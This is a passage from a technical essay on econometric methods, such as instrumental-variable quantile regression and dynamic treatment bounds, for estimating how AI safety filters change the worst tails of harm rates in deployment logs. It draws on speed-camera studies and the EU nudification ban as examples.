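$$P\big(Y \le q(D,t) \mid Z\big) = t.$$

With two approval speeds, this gives two equations in two unknowns, $q(0,t)$ and $q(1,t)$. In the example, $q(0,t) = 100$ without the filter and $q(1,t) = 60$ with it solve both equations. Under quick approval, 4.4% of cells have the filter and a rate above 60, and 1.0% have no filter and a rate above 100. Under slow approval, the figures are 2.4% and 3.0%. Each pair adds up to 5.4%, so $t$ is 0.946. Under the model, putting the filter on every cell would lower the 0.946 quantile from 100 to 60.

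Wüthrich (2015), in *Semiparametric estimation of quantile treatment effects with endogeneity*, gives a formula that shows where the always-covered cells come in:

$$F_0(y) = (1-p_0)\,F(y \mid D=0, Z=0) + p_0\,F(y' \mid D=1, Z=0).$$

$p_0$ is coverage under slow approval, which is 30% in the example. The rate $y'$ is set so that as many compliers exceed it with the filter as exceed $y$ without it. For compliers, 100 without the filter corresponds to 60 with it, and under the model the same correspondence holds for always-covered cells. With the filter on, 8% of those cells are above 60, so under the model 8% would be above 100 with it off. The total is therefore 3% + 0.3 × 8% = 5.4%.

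Incident cells respond as compliers do at the same harm rates, which answers the objection about them, but only at rates that some compliers reach. Suppose no complier ever exceeds 300, with or without the filter. Above that rate, the only covered cells are those that are covered at both approval speeds, and the only uncovered cells are those that are covered at neither. The two equations are then identical, so we cannot determine both quantiles from the log.

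Unlike the control function, the model places almost no restriction on how the developer decides which cells get the filter. The decision can have several hidden causes, and more pressure can delay a rollout in some cells and speed it up in others. In *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression*, Chernozhukov and colleagues also point out that the instrument may be related to the hidden causes of treatment, as long as it is unrelated to the ranks. For example, approval could be faster for teams with better-prepared engineers, which the complier approach doesn't allow, if preparation has nothing to do with harm.

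### Searching for the effect

Real logs contain other characteristics that affect harm, and solving the equations directly becomes difficult. Chernozhukov and Hansen's usual estimator, called inverse quantile regression, tries out possible effects until it finds one that makes approval speed irrelevant:

1. **List candidates.** Choose a quantile $t$ and a list of possible effects, such as every hundredth of a log10 unit from −1 to 1.
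2. **Undo the effect.** For a candidate $a$, subtract $a$ from the log harm rate of every covered cell.
3. **Run a regression.** Use ordinary quantile regression at $t$ to predict the adjusted rates from the recorded characteristics and approval speed.
4. **Score the candidate.** Divide the coefficient on approval speed by its standard error, and square the result. Call this $W(a)$.
5. **Pick the winner.** The estimate is the candidate with the smallest $W(a)$.
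6. **Find the confidence set.** With one instrument, the 95% confidence set contains every candidate for which $W(a)$ is at most 3.84.

In the example, a candidate effect of zero leaves 2.2% of cells above 100 under quick approval and 3.7% under slow approval. Approval speed still predicts harm, so zero is the wrong effect. A candidate of −0.22 raises each covered cell's rate by two thirds, so a rate of 60 becomes 100. The share above 100 is then 5.4% at both speeds.

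The confidence set remains valid if approval speed hardly affects coverage, or if there are too few compliers in the tail. In those cases it may include most of the list, which is a useful warning. But the method relies on large samples, and only about ten of 1,000 cells lie above the 0.99 quantile. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe an exact alternative. At the true quantiles, each cell falls at or below its threshold with probability exactly $t$, so an analyst can simulate the test's distribution for any number of independent cells. This takes a lot of computation when there are many characteristics.

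The grid search normally assumes that the filter has the same effect at a given quantile whatever the cell's recorded characteristics. Letting the effect differ between two languages would turn a list of 201 candidates into 40,401 pairs. Wüthrich's formula avoids the search when the treatment is either on or off. It needs only the coverage rates and the distributions of harm for each combination of coverage and approval speed. Logit or probit models can estimate these for cells with given characteristics. Wüthrich used the formula to reanalyse 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that American employers offer. Participation had a moderate effect on savings at low quantiles and a large one at high quantiles, and the estimates differed substantially from those of a model that assumed a uniform effect across characteristics.

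Both estimators first give quantiles among cells with the same characteristics, so an analyst has to average the distributions across those characteristics to get the tail for all cells together, as with the control variable.

Harm rates based on small counts cause another problem, because the first step of the derivation fails when many cells share the same rate, such as the rate for no recorded harm. Chernozhukov and Hansen show that the equation then becomes a set of inequalities, which give a range of possible effects.

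### When the filter changes the order of the cells

Chernozhukov and colleagues use 401(k) plans to show how rank similarity can fail. Some employers match part of what their workers save in the plan. The match adds only to participants' wealth, so it affects how workers would rank with the plan but not without it.

A filter that stops one kind of misuse can break the condition more severely. A scandal over sexualised images might lead a developer to put an image filter on all its image tools at once, making them the always-covered cells. The compliers would mostly be other products, which produce few such images. Suppose the filter cuts the harm rate by 90% in image tools but lowers the upper quantiles among compliers by only 40%. If an image tool and a companion chatbot both had a rate of 100 without the filter, the filter would lower the image tool's rate to 10 but might lower the chatbot's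 only to 60.

The cells have changed places in the ranking for the same reason that the filter was rolled out. Chernozhukov and Hansen's model would still imply that 8% of the always-covered cells would be above 100 without the filter, because 8% are above 60 with it. But an image tool at 100 without the filter would be at 10 with it, so the correct figure is the share of always-covered cells above 10 with the filter. If that share is 40%, the total share of cells above 100 without the filter is 3% + 0.3 × 40% = 15%, almost three times the model's 5.4%. The analyst would therefore greatly underestimate how much of the tail the filter removed.

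Developers usually choose a safeguard because it targets the misuse in the news, so this kind of failure should be common. Comparing image tools only with other image tools could restore rank similarity. But if every image tool got the filter because of the scandal, approval speed didn't affect whether any of them got it, so there are no compliers among them from which to estimate the filter's effect.

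The condition is partly testable, and Chernozhukov and colleagues cite two published tests. A simple check uses the characteristics recorded in the log. If one type of product ranks high among compliers without the filter but low among compliers with it, ranks are not similar. The check cannot cover always-covered cells because they are never observed without the filter.

### A weaker condition gives a range

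Han and Xu explain in more detail why rank similarity is restrictive. They show that, under a further technical condition, it is equivalent to a requirement on any two groups of cells that respond differently to the instrument. If one group has the worse distribution of harm with the filter either on or off, it must also have the worse distribution in the other state. A group's distribution is worse if, for every harm rate, at least as large a share of its cells exceeds that rate.

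They propose keeping only one direction. Their condition holds if a cell's rank without treatment is its rank with treatment plus extra noise, and the noise is unrelated to why the cell was treated. One of their examples is vaccination, which makes people's health more predictable by protecting them from some shocks. A filter could likewise make harm more predictable if it blocked the tricks that cause random surges.

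In the invented log, always-covered cells exceed 60 twice as often as compliers when the filter is on (8% against 4%), and they exceed 100 about 2.3 times as often. If we assume that, with the filter on, they exceed every rate between one and three times as often as compliers, then under Han and Xu's condition the same limits apply with the filter off. With the filter off, 4% of compliers would be above 100, so between 4% and 12% of always-covered cells would be too. Adding the other groups gives a total between 4.2% and 6.6%, compared with 3% to 33% without the condition.

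Han and Xu's method uses linear programming to find the combination of complier groups that gives the tightest bound. It works better with more instrument values. If the app store had four approval speeds instead of two, some compliers would get the filter at all but the slowest speed, and these might resemble the always-covered cells more closely than other compliers do. In Han and Xu's simulations, the bounds narrowed as the number of instrument values rose from two to five. Having more than two values also lets researchers test the condition among compliers.

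The bounds do not solve the image filter problem, where the true total was 15%, well outside the range of 4.2% to 6.6%. An image tool at 10 with the filter would be at 100 without it, while a complier at 10 might be at 17. Han and Xu's condition rules out a difference that depends on the cause of the rollout, as this one does.

The bounds from Han and Xu's method also depend on whether harm rates are noisier with or without the intervention. If determined users share ways around a filter, harm rates might be less predictable with the filter. The method then bounds the effect for uncovered cells, not covered ones.

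Their simulations also don't show how well the estimates work in the tail. For samples of 1,000 to 4,000, they solved the linear programme only between the 25th and 75th percentiles, because the solution can become unstable outside that range. For percentiles outside it, they reused the solutions from the middle.

### Users within a cell

A developer may care less about which cells are worst than about the users at greatest risk within each cell. Chetverikov, Larsen and Palmer (2015), in *IV Quantile Regression for Group-level Treatments*, provide a method for treatments that vary between groups when the outcome varies among the people in each group. In a log, the groups are cells and the people are users. Suppose a classifier gives each user a weekly risk score based on the replies they received. The method has two steps:

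1. In each cell, find the quantile of interest, such as the 0.9 quantile of users' scores. To adjust for user characteristics, run a quantile regression in each cell and keep the intercept.
2. Use two-stage least squares, the standard instrumental-variable regression for averages, to estimate how the filter changes these quantiles, with approval speed as the instrument.

With two approval speeds and no other characteristics, the second step is a division. If the 0.9 quantile averages 0.30 in cells with quick approval and 0.34 in cells with slow approval, the estimated effect is −0.04/0.5 = −0.08. The analyst can use the usual two-stage least squares standard errors, without adjusting for the first step, and can allow for correlation between cells of the same product.

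The incident that prompted the rollout is a hidden cause that raises scores throughout the cell, possibly by different amounts at different quantiles. Chetverikov and colleagues show that such causes would bias a single quantile regression on all users even if they were unrelated to rollouts, because they act like noise in the outcome.

Cells need many users because quantile estimates are biased in small samples. According to *Minimum Distance Estimation of Quantile Panel Data Models* (2025), which extends this approach, the bias shrinks only as the number of observations per group grows. Chetverikov and colleagues' theory requires $G^{2/3}\log N/N$ to approach zero, where $G$ is the number of cells and $N$ is the number of users in the smallest cell. With 1,000 cells, this quantity is 0.69 if the smallest cell has 1,000 users and 0.01 if it has 100,000.

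The theory also excludes quantiles very close to 0 or 1. It assumes a continuous outcome, so counts of harmful outputs per user are a poor choice. Most users in the Grok image study, for example, had a count of zero.

Chetverikov and colleagues applied their method to wages in 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007, and found that competition from Chinese imports reduced the wages of low earners more than those of high earners. Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *IV regression with distribution-valued outcomes*, reexamined this with a method that adjusts the estimated quantiles so that higher quantiles are never below lower ones. In simulations, the adjustment reduced estimation error by up to 63% when the instrument was weak. Using confidence bands that cover the whole range of quantiles at once, they found evidence of a fall in wages only between the 10th and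 35th percentiles. They found no such evidence for the very lowest earners, for whom the earlier result might have suggested the largest fall.

Van Dijcke and Wüthrich also explain that the estimate describes a change in each group's distribution, so it does not require people to keep their ranks. It includes changes in who belongs to the group, such as the riskiest users leaving a chatbot because of a filter. Holding user characteristics fixed would remove some of this change, but the result would no longer describe what happened to the group as a whole.

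Incident cells remain a problem. If the filter's effect varies between cells, two-stage least squares with an on/off filter and two approval speeds gives the average effect among compliers. That average excludes cells that would have had the filter at either approval speed, as it did when the outcome was a cell's harm rate.

Chen (2022), in *Quantile Regression with Group-level Treatments*, objects that Chetverikov and colleagues' model lets a treatment's effect vary among people in a group but not between groups. A filter might have little effect on the riskiest users in an ordinary cell and a large effect on the riskiest users in a cell where an evasion trick is spreading, and the model can't represent that difference. Chen keeps the first step but replaces two-stage least squares with an instrumental quantile regression across groups. Each effect then depends on the user's rank within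 the cell and the cell's rank among all cells. An analyst could estimate how the filter changes the 0.9 quantile of users' scores in the worst tenth of cells. But the second step uses the same kind of equation as Chernozhukov and Hansen's model, so its estimates could be wrong in the same way if the filter is aimed at the misuse behind the incident.

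## What could shift rollout timing without itself changing harm?

All of these methods need an instrument, and the app-store queue used so far is a made-up example. A real instrument has to meet the same three conditions: it changes coverage, is unrelated to the hidden causes of harm, and affects harm only through the safeguard.

To estimate effects on quantiles, the instrument must be unrelated to the whole distribution of hidden risk, not just its average. Suppose a filter does nothing, and cells with quick and slow approval have the same average log harm rate but standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5 log10 units, respectively. An instrumental-variable estimate of the average effect would correctly be zero. But the 0.99 quantile of the harm rate is 71% higher (0.23 log10 units) in the cells with quick approval, and an analyst using a quantile method would wrongly attribute this difference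 to the filter.

If a developer recorded approval times only roughly, the errors could violate the joint independence that control functions and complier methods require. Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that their model, which does not require this independence, can tolerate such errors.

### Which conditions can an analyst test?

An analyst can easily check whether the instrument changes coverage, but the other two conditions are much harder to test. *Testability of instrument validity under continuous endogenous variables* (2018) proves computer scientist Judea Pearl's conjecture that an analyst cannot detect an invalid instrument from any data if exposure is continuous, like a filter's strictness, and the analyst assumes nothing about how exposure and harm arise.

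When the filter is either on or off, the assumptions can be tested further with a method Kitagawa published in 2015. In the invented log from the discussion of compliers, 1.2% of cells with quick approval had the filter on and a harm rate above 100, compared with 0.7% of cells with slow approval. If the assumptions hold, compliers account for this difference, so it cannot be negative. If clearly more of the slow cells than the quick cells, as a percentage, had the filter on and a harm rate within some range, at least one assumption would be false. Passing the test is only weak evidence for the assumptions, because an app redesign that raised harm by a few percent would probably not reverse any of these differences.

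*Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (Guo and Li, 2024) proposes a stronger test that relies on stronger assumptions. The test works for continuous exposure and, under extra conditions, detects every invalid instrument. It assumes an additive model, in which hidden causes raise or lower harm by the same amount at every level of exposure. The strict filter that widened the tail in the control-function example would violate this assumption.

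An analyst with two instruments can also check whether they produce similar estimates, although the estimates may agree because both instruments have the same flaw. On a deployment log, I would start with a simpler check that compares harm rates from before the safeguard existed. Cells that later had quick approval and cells that later had slow approval should have had similar distributions in that period, at the 0.99 quantile as well as the median. This check cannot detect the effect of a redesign that arrives in the same update as the safeguard.

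### Speed cameras that courts and politicians switched on and off

*Effects of Speed Cameras on Intersection Accidents* (Willardsen, 2021) covers three intersections in Dayton, Ohio, where the city began using speed cameras in January 2003. In December 2014 the state's Supreme Court upheld cities' right to use them. State legislators responded by requiring a police officer beside each camera, and Dayton switched its cameras off in July 2015. The court struck down parts of that law in 2017, so the city switched the cameras back on between February and April 2018. Legislators then moved to cut each city's state funding by the amount its cameras earned. Dayton quietly switched its cameras off again in September 2019.

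Willardsen used two sets of records. Police data from 2000 to early 2018 cover only intersections with cameras, so they allow a before-and-after comparison. State data from mid-2013 to 2020 also cover other intersections. Willardsen used 42 of these, all at least three quarters of a mile from the speed cameras, as a comparison group.

| Comparison | Estimated reduction from cameras | Standard error |
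|---|---|---|
| Installation in 2003 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Installation, leaving out 2000 and 2001 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Switch-off in 2015 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Switch-off and return, against other intersections | 0.29 | 0.17 |

*Accidents per intersection per month.*

Accidents fell by 0.55 a month after the cameras were installed but rose by only 0.29 after they were switched off. Willardsen attributes the difference to regression to the mean. Accidents were unusually common in 2000 and 2001, which probably prompted the city to consider cameras, and they had already become less common by 2002. Leaving out those two years brings the estimates closer together.

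The later switches are more informative because the courts and legislators were arguing about cities' powers and revenue, not about a recent spike at three intersections. The cameras also went off and then came back, so a change in traffic could imitate their effect only if it coincided with one switch and reversed at the next. As a check, Willardsen took the period when the cameras were off and pretended 20,000 times that they had come on at random dates. The estimated effects averaged about zero, as they should.

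The estimated fall in accidents is 0.3 a month, or about 18.5%. The evidence is stronger for injury accidents, which fell by 0.14 a month, or 41%. These are average effects, and deaths and serious injuries were too rare to study separately. The standard errors in the comparison with other intersections are probably too small because there were only three camera sites. A developer would need similar switches across many products to learn anything about the 0.99 quantile.

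News of the 2019 switch-off did not spread widely until March 2020, so drivers presumably thought the cameras were still on. Willardsen estimated a reduction of 0.21 accidents a month when counting the cameras as off from September, and 0.27 when counting them as still on. Users might likewise stop trying a request that a filter has blocked, and not notice for weeks that the filter is down. Counting those weeks as unprotected would make the filter look less effective than it is.

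### Candidates in a developer's records

The most credible candidate is the random order of a staged rollout, in which a safeguard reaches a few users first and everyone later. Because the order is random, it is unrelated to hidden risk. If the developer randomises individual accounts, however, coverage will be about the same in every cell at any moment. The analyst would then have to split each cell into covered and uncovered accounts, which makes the counts smaller and noisier. Randomising whole products or regions avoids this problem. The plan is most likely to fail when the developer responds to an incident by abandoning the order and covering the affected product at once. The planned order would still be a valid instrument, but it would give no information about that product.

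Release calendars can also shift rollout timing. Suppose a developer ships updates every second Tuesday. If an incident occurs just before an update's deadline, the safeguard can go out within days, but if it occurs just after, the safeguard has to wait another two weeks. Like the app-store queue, a release calendar can't isolate the safeguard's effect if something else in the same update changes harm. An analyst could measure how harm usually changes after updates with no safety content, but this helps only if the changes in those updates are similar to the ones shipped alongside the safeguard.

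Code freezes, when a company stops shipping changes, can cause longer delays. But harm rates would probably change during a winter holiday freeze anyway, because people use chatbots differently then. Teenagers are out of school, and some users are lonelier. Comparing the freeze with the same weeks in years when no safeguard was waiting to ship would remove the usual holiday pattern, but not anything unusual about the year of the delay.

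Developers have little control over app-store delays, but reviewers might examine an app more slowly after a scandal, so the riskiest products would face the longest delays. The average delay for unrelated apps submitted on the same day would be a safer instrument than the product's own delay.

Shortages of computing capacity could produce something like the Dayton switches. A safeguard that sends conversations to a slower reasoning model uses a lot of capacity, so a developer might postpone it or turn it off during a shortage. But many shortages come from surges in use, which may have the same cause as the harm, as with X's record engagement during the Grok scandal. A power failure at a data centre would be better, unless the developer responds by moving users to a smaller, less safe model.

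Incidents at other companies are the least convincing candidate. A scandal at one company can hurry its competitors into adding safeguards, but the competitors' users also learn from it what to try. If the first company then restricts its product, some of its users may move to a competitor and make the same requests there. Such incidents are more plausible candidates when they involve a different kind of harm from the one being measured. For example, a scandal about suicide might lead a competitor to review all its safeguards and bring forward a filter for weapons advice.

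### The EU's ban on nudification apps

Legal deadlines look useful because developers cannot move them. The EU now bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban also covers general image tools that people could foreseeably misuse in this way, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards such as refusal training or filters. If a developer adds a filter on 2 December only because of the deadline, the timing does not depend on harm that week.

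Lawmakers acted because of earlier harm. The regulation's preamble cites the "widespread use" of such systems, and Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, trace the push for a ban to the Grok scandal. I don't think this invalidates the date as an instrument for a short comparison, because lawmakers had settled it by July and a spike in November could not have changed it. In a longer comparison, however, an analyst who used all of 2026 as the baseline would include the January surge and mistake some of the later decline for an effect of the ban.

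Early action by companies is a bigger problem. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced the political agreement on 7 May, which gave companies almost seven months' notice of the December deadline. Some had acted even before that. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* attributes the January limits on Grok to mounting pressure on xAI. If a company already had safeguards in place, the deadline may not have changed its coverage. Companies that waited may also differ from those that acted early in ways that affect harm.

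The riskiest services seem to have hardly responded so far. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. In a test of ten sites with an AI-generated photograph of a person, none rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The one leading site that appeared to have gone offline was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Enforcement may close more sites, but regulators will probably go after the worst ones first, so the date of enforcement, unlike the date of the ban, would depend on harm.

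Other things changed on 2 December. The Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading. If the stores respond by removing apps, harm could fall without any developer improving its safeguards. Reviewers might also start taking longer over image tools, which would make the app-store queue an invalid instrument for those tools. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a grace period ended the same day, so providers of older generative AI systems must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form.

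An analyst could compare the EU with other countries to estimate the combined effect of everything that began that day, but not the effect of one filter. The comparison would fail for developers that introduced their safeguards worldwide. The measured harm rate also depends on which images count as harmful. Seck and Maier point out that many of Grok's images, such as women in bikinis, might fall outside the ban, so a harm rate that included them could stay high even if every company complied.

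### An instrument can be strong on average and weak in the tail

Suppose a log contains 1,000 cells, and 100 of them are high-risk. Half of the high-risk cells and half of the others have quick app-store approval. In the high-risk cells, the developer usually bypasses the queue.

| Cells | Filter on, quick approval | Filter on, slow approval | Difference | F-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary | 84% | 24% | 60 points | 510 |
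| 100 high-risk | 96% | 94% | 2 points | 0.2 |
| All 1,000 | 85% | 31% | 54 points | 430 |

*Invented figures. The F-statistic is the squared ratio of the difference to its standard error.*

Economists often treat an F-statistic below 10 as a sign of a weak instrument. Here it is 430, so the instrument seems very strong for the log as a whole. Among the high-risk cells, however, 48 of 50 have the filter when approval is quick and 47 of 50 when it is slow, a difference of one cell.

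A weak instrument also magnifies small flaws. Suppose regions with quick approval have harm rates about 5% (0.02 log10 units) higher for some unrelated reason. The estimated average effect is the difference in log harm rates divided by the difference in coverage. In ordinary cells, where coverage differs by 0.60, the flaw adds $0.02/0.60 = 0.03$ to the estimate, an error of about 8%. In high-risk cells, where coverage differs by only 0.02, it adds $0.02/0.02 = 1$, an error of a factor of ten.

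The quantile model depends on the cells close to the quantile of interest. Under Chernozhukov and colleagues' condition, the ratio of covered cells near the quantile with the filter on to uncovered cells near the quantile with it off must differ between quick and slow approval. Chernozhukov and Hansen describe the same requirement as a link between instrument and treatment, with more weight on observations near the quantile. The condition is easy to meet if no cell can get the filter under slow approval, because the ratio is then zero for the slow cells.

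*A first-stage representation for instrumental variables quantile regression* (2021) proposes a test of whether an instrument is related to treatment at a particular quantile. In its simulations, some instruments that were no use for estimating the average effect still worked at certain quantiles. It has no equivalent of the F-statistic rule, however, and recommends methods that remain valid when instruments are weak, such as the confidence set from inverse quantile regression. Cherodian and Tchuente also found a strong instrument where tests based on averages suggested a weak one, but they looked at the distribution of exposure, not of the outcome.

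An instrument's strength can also vary between groups of observations. *Gradient Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variable Quantile Regressions* (2024) notes that a few clusters, such as US states, may provide most of the information while others provide almost none, and it develops an inference method for data with a small number of such clusters. In a deployment log, the clusters would be products, and an estimate that seemed to describe all of them might come mainly from two low-risk writing tools.

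### Checking strength by predicted risk

An analyst can look for this problem before estimating any effect:

1. Use records from before the incident to predict each cell's harm rate without the safeguard, from its past harm, topics and typical conversation length.
2. Sort the cells by predicted risk into groups, such as the bottom half, the next 40% and the top 10%.
3. Measure how much the instrument changes coverage in each group, allowing for correlation between cells of the same product.
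4. Check in each group that the instrument is unrelated to harm before the rollout.

The analyst should group cells by predicted harm, not by harm after the rollout. With the latter, a filter that works would move some covered cells out of the worst group, and the analyst would be measuring coverage among the cells where the filter failed.

Predictions will miss some of the cells in the tail. In the two-week example of the useless filter, lasting differences between cells made up 36% of the variance in log harm rates. Even if an analyst knew every cell's usual harm rate exactly, the tenth of cells with the highest usual rates would contain only about 65% of the worst 1% in a given week. The other 35% would be in the worst 1% mostly because of temporary events, which are also the most likely to prompt an emergency rollout. An instrument could therefore look strong in the top tenth and still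 be weak in the actual tail. If developers recorded which safeguards skipped the normal release process, an analyst could count the cells whose coverage the instrument could not have changed.

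## What changes when incidents and interventions keep answering each other?

The methods so far give each cell a single exposure, but developers usually make more than one change. X, for example, limited Grok's image creation on 8 January 2026 and again six days later. Harm this week affects which safeguards ship next week, and those safeguards change next week's harm, which then affects the following week's rollouts.

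To define effects in such a loop, an analyst has to index outcomes by the whole history of interventions. Let $d_t$ be 1 if a filter is on in week $t$ and 0 if it is off. Then $Y_3(1,0,0)$ is the harm rate a cell would have in week 3 if the filter had been on in week 1 only. Comparing it with $Y_3(0,0,1)$ shows whether the week 3 harm rate is lower when the filter is on only in week 1 or only in week 3. There are eight possible histories over three weeks and about 4.5 quadrillion over a year, so in practice an analyst compares only a few.

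Han (2018), in *Identification in Nonparametric Models for Dynamic Treatment Effects*, uses outcomes of this kind and assumes that harm in a given week depends only on interventions up to that week. An announcement can break this assumption. If users hear in week 2 that a feature will close in week 3, they may rush to misuse it before then.

### Past harm is both a cause and a result of rollouts

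Suppose a developer randomly gives half its cells a filter in week 1. In week 2, harm surges in 20% of the cells with the filter and 60% of those without it. In week 3, the developer reroutes sensitive conversations to a safer model in 75% of the cells that had a surge and 25% of the others. The table gives the share of cells with more than 100 harmful outputs per 100,000 messages in week 3.

| Week 2 | No rerouting in week 3 | Rerouting in week 3 |
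|---|---|---|
| Surge | 4% | 2% |
| No surge | 1% | 0.5% |

*Invented figures.*

The filter affects week 3 only by preventing surges in week 2. If no cell had either safeguard, 60% would surge in week 2, and $0.6 \times 4\% + 0.4 \times 1\% = 2.8\%$ would be above 100 in week 3. If every cell had both, $0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 0.5\% = 0.8\%$ would be above 100 in week 3. Together the safeguards cut this share by 71%.

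An analyst who holds week 2's harm fixed would compare cells in the same row of the table. Rerouting would correctly appear to halve the share, but the filter would appear to do nothing, because its only effect was to prevent surges.

Ignoring week 2's harm leads to a different error. Of the cells that actually had neither safeguard, 2.0% are above 100, compared with 1.1% of those that had both. The apparent reduction is only 43% because the developer mostly rerouted conversations in cells where harm was already high.

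The calculation that gave 2.8% and 0.8% avoids both errors. It uses week 2's harm to compare rerouted cells with similar cells, then averages over the surges that would occur with the filter and, separately, without it. But it requires that nothing outside the log influenced both rerouting and harm. Biostatisticians call this condition sequential randomisation, meaning that among cells with the same record so far, the next intervention is as good as random.

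Hidden causes can distort the comparison further. If a trick for evading safeguards raised harm in both weeks, a cell that had a surge despite the filter probably had an especially persistent trick, so comparing it with an unfiltered cell that also had a surge could make the filter look harmful.

### A hidden cause in every week

Han's model drops sequential randomisation. In its simplest form the outcome $Y_t$ is a yes-or-no event, such as a harm rate above 100, and two rules describe each week:

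$$Y_t = 1 \text{ if } \mu_t \ge U_t, \qquad D_t = 1 \text{ if } \pi_t \ge V_t.$$

The harm score $\mu_t$ depends on last week's outcome, this week's coverage and an outside variable, $X_t$. The rollout score $\pi_t$ depends on last week's outcome and coverage and on a different outside variable, $Z_t$. Each score has to reach a hidden threshold, and the threshold for harm may depend on whether the filter is on. $U_t$ contains the hidden causes of harm, and $V_t$ contains the hidden causes of the rollout. These causes can be related in any way, within a week or across weeks, so a worry that staff had in week 1 but never wrote down may be linked to harm in week 3.

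The model needs both outside variables in every week, a requirement called two-way exclusion. $Z_t$ is an ordinary instrument, such as approval speed. $X_t$ does the reverse, affecting harm but not the rollout decision. Han's example is a doctor who chooses a treatment before knowing everything that will affect the patient's health by the next visit. For a chatbot, $X_t$ might be a regional storm that keeps people indoors and talking to companion products for longer. A distressing news story would not work, because it could also prompt a rollout the following week.

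The second variable helps to fill in outcomes that nobody observed:

1. Take cells with the same record so far.
2. Use approval speed to isolate compliers, with the same subtraction as for a single rollout. Suppose 3% of compliers are above 100 with the filter on in stormy weeks, and 3% are above 100 with it off in calm weeks. A storm then exactly offsets the filter.
3. Apply this match to all covered cells. If 5% of them are above 100 in stormy weeks, 5% would have been above 100 in calm weeks without the filter.
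4. Do this for the last week first, then work back to week 1, using each week's results to fill in the one before.

Step 3 extends a match found among compliers to other cells, so it needs a form of rank similarity to hold each week. Among cells with the same past ranks and the same hidden causes of rollouts up to this week, switching this week's filter on or off must not change the distribution of ranks now or later. A filter aimed at the misuse that prompted it would violate this condition, as it did with a single rollout, and a developer that keeps responding to the news may violate it repeatedly.

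Storms would also have to affect harm strongly enough to offset the filter. If the filter halves the share of cells above 100 and a storm raises it by only a tenth, no match exists. The analyst still learns from step 2 that the filter's effect is larger than the storm's, and can use this to derive upper and lower bounds. Han notes that even wide bounds may rule out some histories as worse than others, which might be all a developer needs to choose a rollout schedule.

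The method needs data from many cells, but only for a few weeks. With two approval speeds and two kinds of weather each week, a cell can reach week 3 with any of 128 records of approval, weather, coverage and week 2 harm. A log of 1,000 cells would have about eight cells per record on average. The analyst can pool the matches from records with the same week 2 harm, because the match is the same for all of them under the model.

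Han's results concern averages, which for a yes-or-no outcome are shares. The model also allows the final outcome to differ in kind from the earlier ones. An analyst could therefore record whether each cell had a surge in weeks 1 and 2, and whether its rate was above 100 in week 3. Repeating the calculation for 50, 200 and other levels would give the upper part of the distribution for each history, and so its upper quantiles. The assumptions, including a match between storms and the filter, would have to hold at every level, even where very few cells remain.

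### Ranges in place of exact ranks

If no variable like the weather exists, an analyst can still learn something about $V_1$ from each on/off decision. Suppose $V_1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and slow approval puts the filter on 30% of cells in week 1 while quick approval puts it on 80%. A cell with the filter under slow approval must have a $V_1$ between 0 and 0.3, and a cell without it under quick approval must have a $V_1$ between 0.8 and 1.

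*Set-Valued Control Functions* applies this idea to two periods. Whether the cell had a surge in week 1 places $U_1$ in a range, and its coverage in each week does the same for $V_1$ and $V_2$. Together the three ranges form a box that contains the cell's hidden causes. Let $H(d,v)$ be the probability of a surge in week 2 for cells with history $d$ and hidden causes $v$. The observed share must lie between the lowest and highest values of $H$ in the box:

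$$\inf_{v \in \text{box}} H(d,v) \;\le\; P(Y_2 = 1 \mid d, z) \;\le\; \sup_{v \in \text{box}} H(d,v).$$

Here $d$ includes week 1's harm as well as the coverage in both weeks, and $z$ is the pair of approval speeds. If 2% of such cells are above 100, the analyst can reject any version of the model in which the probability never exceeds 1.5% inside their box. Different approval speeds give different boxes, which let the analyst reject different versions. The remaining versions give a range for the effect.

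Cells with a given history are no longer a random sample, so week 2's coverage rate does not directly give the range for $V_2$. The paper therefore treats coverage in week 2 as another outcome, with its own pair of inequalities, and then does the same for week 1.

The bounds are sharp, meaning that no method could narrow them without more assumptions or data. They can also cover distribution functions and quantiles. A continuous harm rate gives infinitely many inequalities, but if the analyst asks only whether a cell's rate is above one chosen level, there are just two for each history and pair of approval speeds. The general framework allows a safeguard to reorder cells freely, although the two-period example uses the same hidden cause of harm whether the safeguard is on or off.

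### Following one change through later weeks

Developers may care more about how long the effect of one change lasts than about complete histories. How long it lasts depends on what they do afterwards. Suppose half of any departure from a cell's usual log10 harm rate carries over to the next week, and making a filter one unit stricter lowers the log10 rate by 0.2. Suppose also that the developer relaxes the filter by one unit for every unit the log10 rate falls.

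| Change in strictness | Effect in the same week | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One unit stricter for a week, then the developer responds | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| One unit stricter for a week, with the next setting held fixed | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| One unit stricter in both weeks | −0.20 | −0.30 |

*Change in log10 harm rate.*

After a week, the falls are 13%, 21% and 50%. The first is the smallest because the developer relaxes the filter when harm drops, which brings some of the harm back.

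Economists who study recessions estimate the first kind of effect on the tail. Growth-at-risk is the 0.05 quantile of future output growth, a level that growth falls below only 5% of the time. Wojciechowski (2024), in *A Structural Approach to Growth-at-Risk*, defines a quantile impulse response as

$$\text{QIR}_\tau(h) = \frac{\partial q_h(\tau \mid d)}{\partial d},$$

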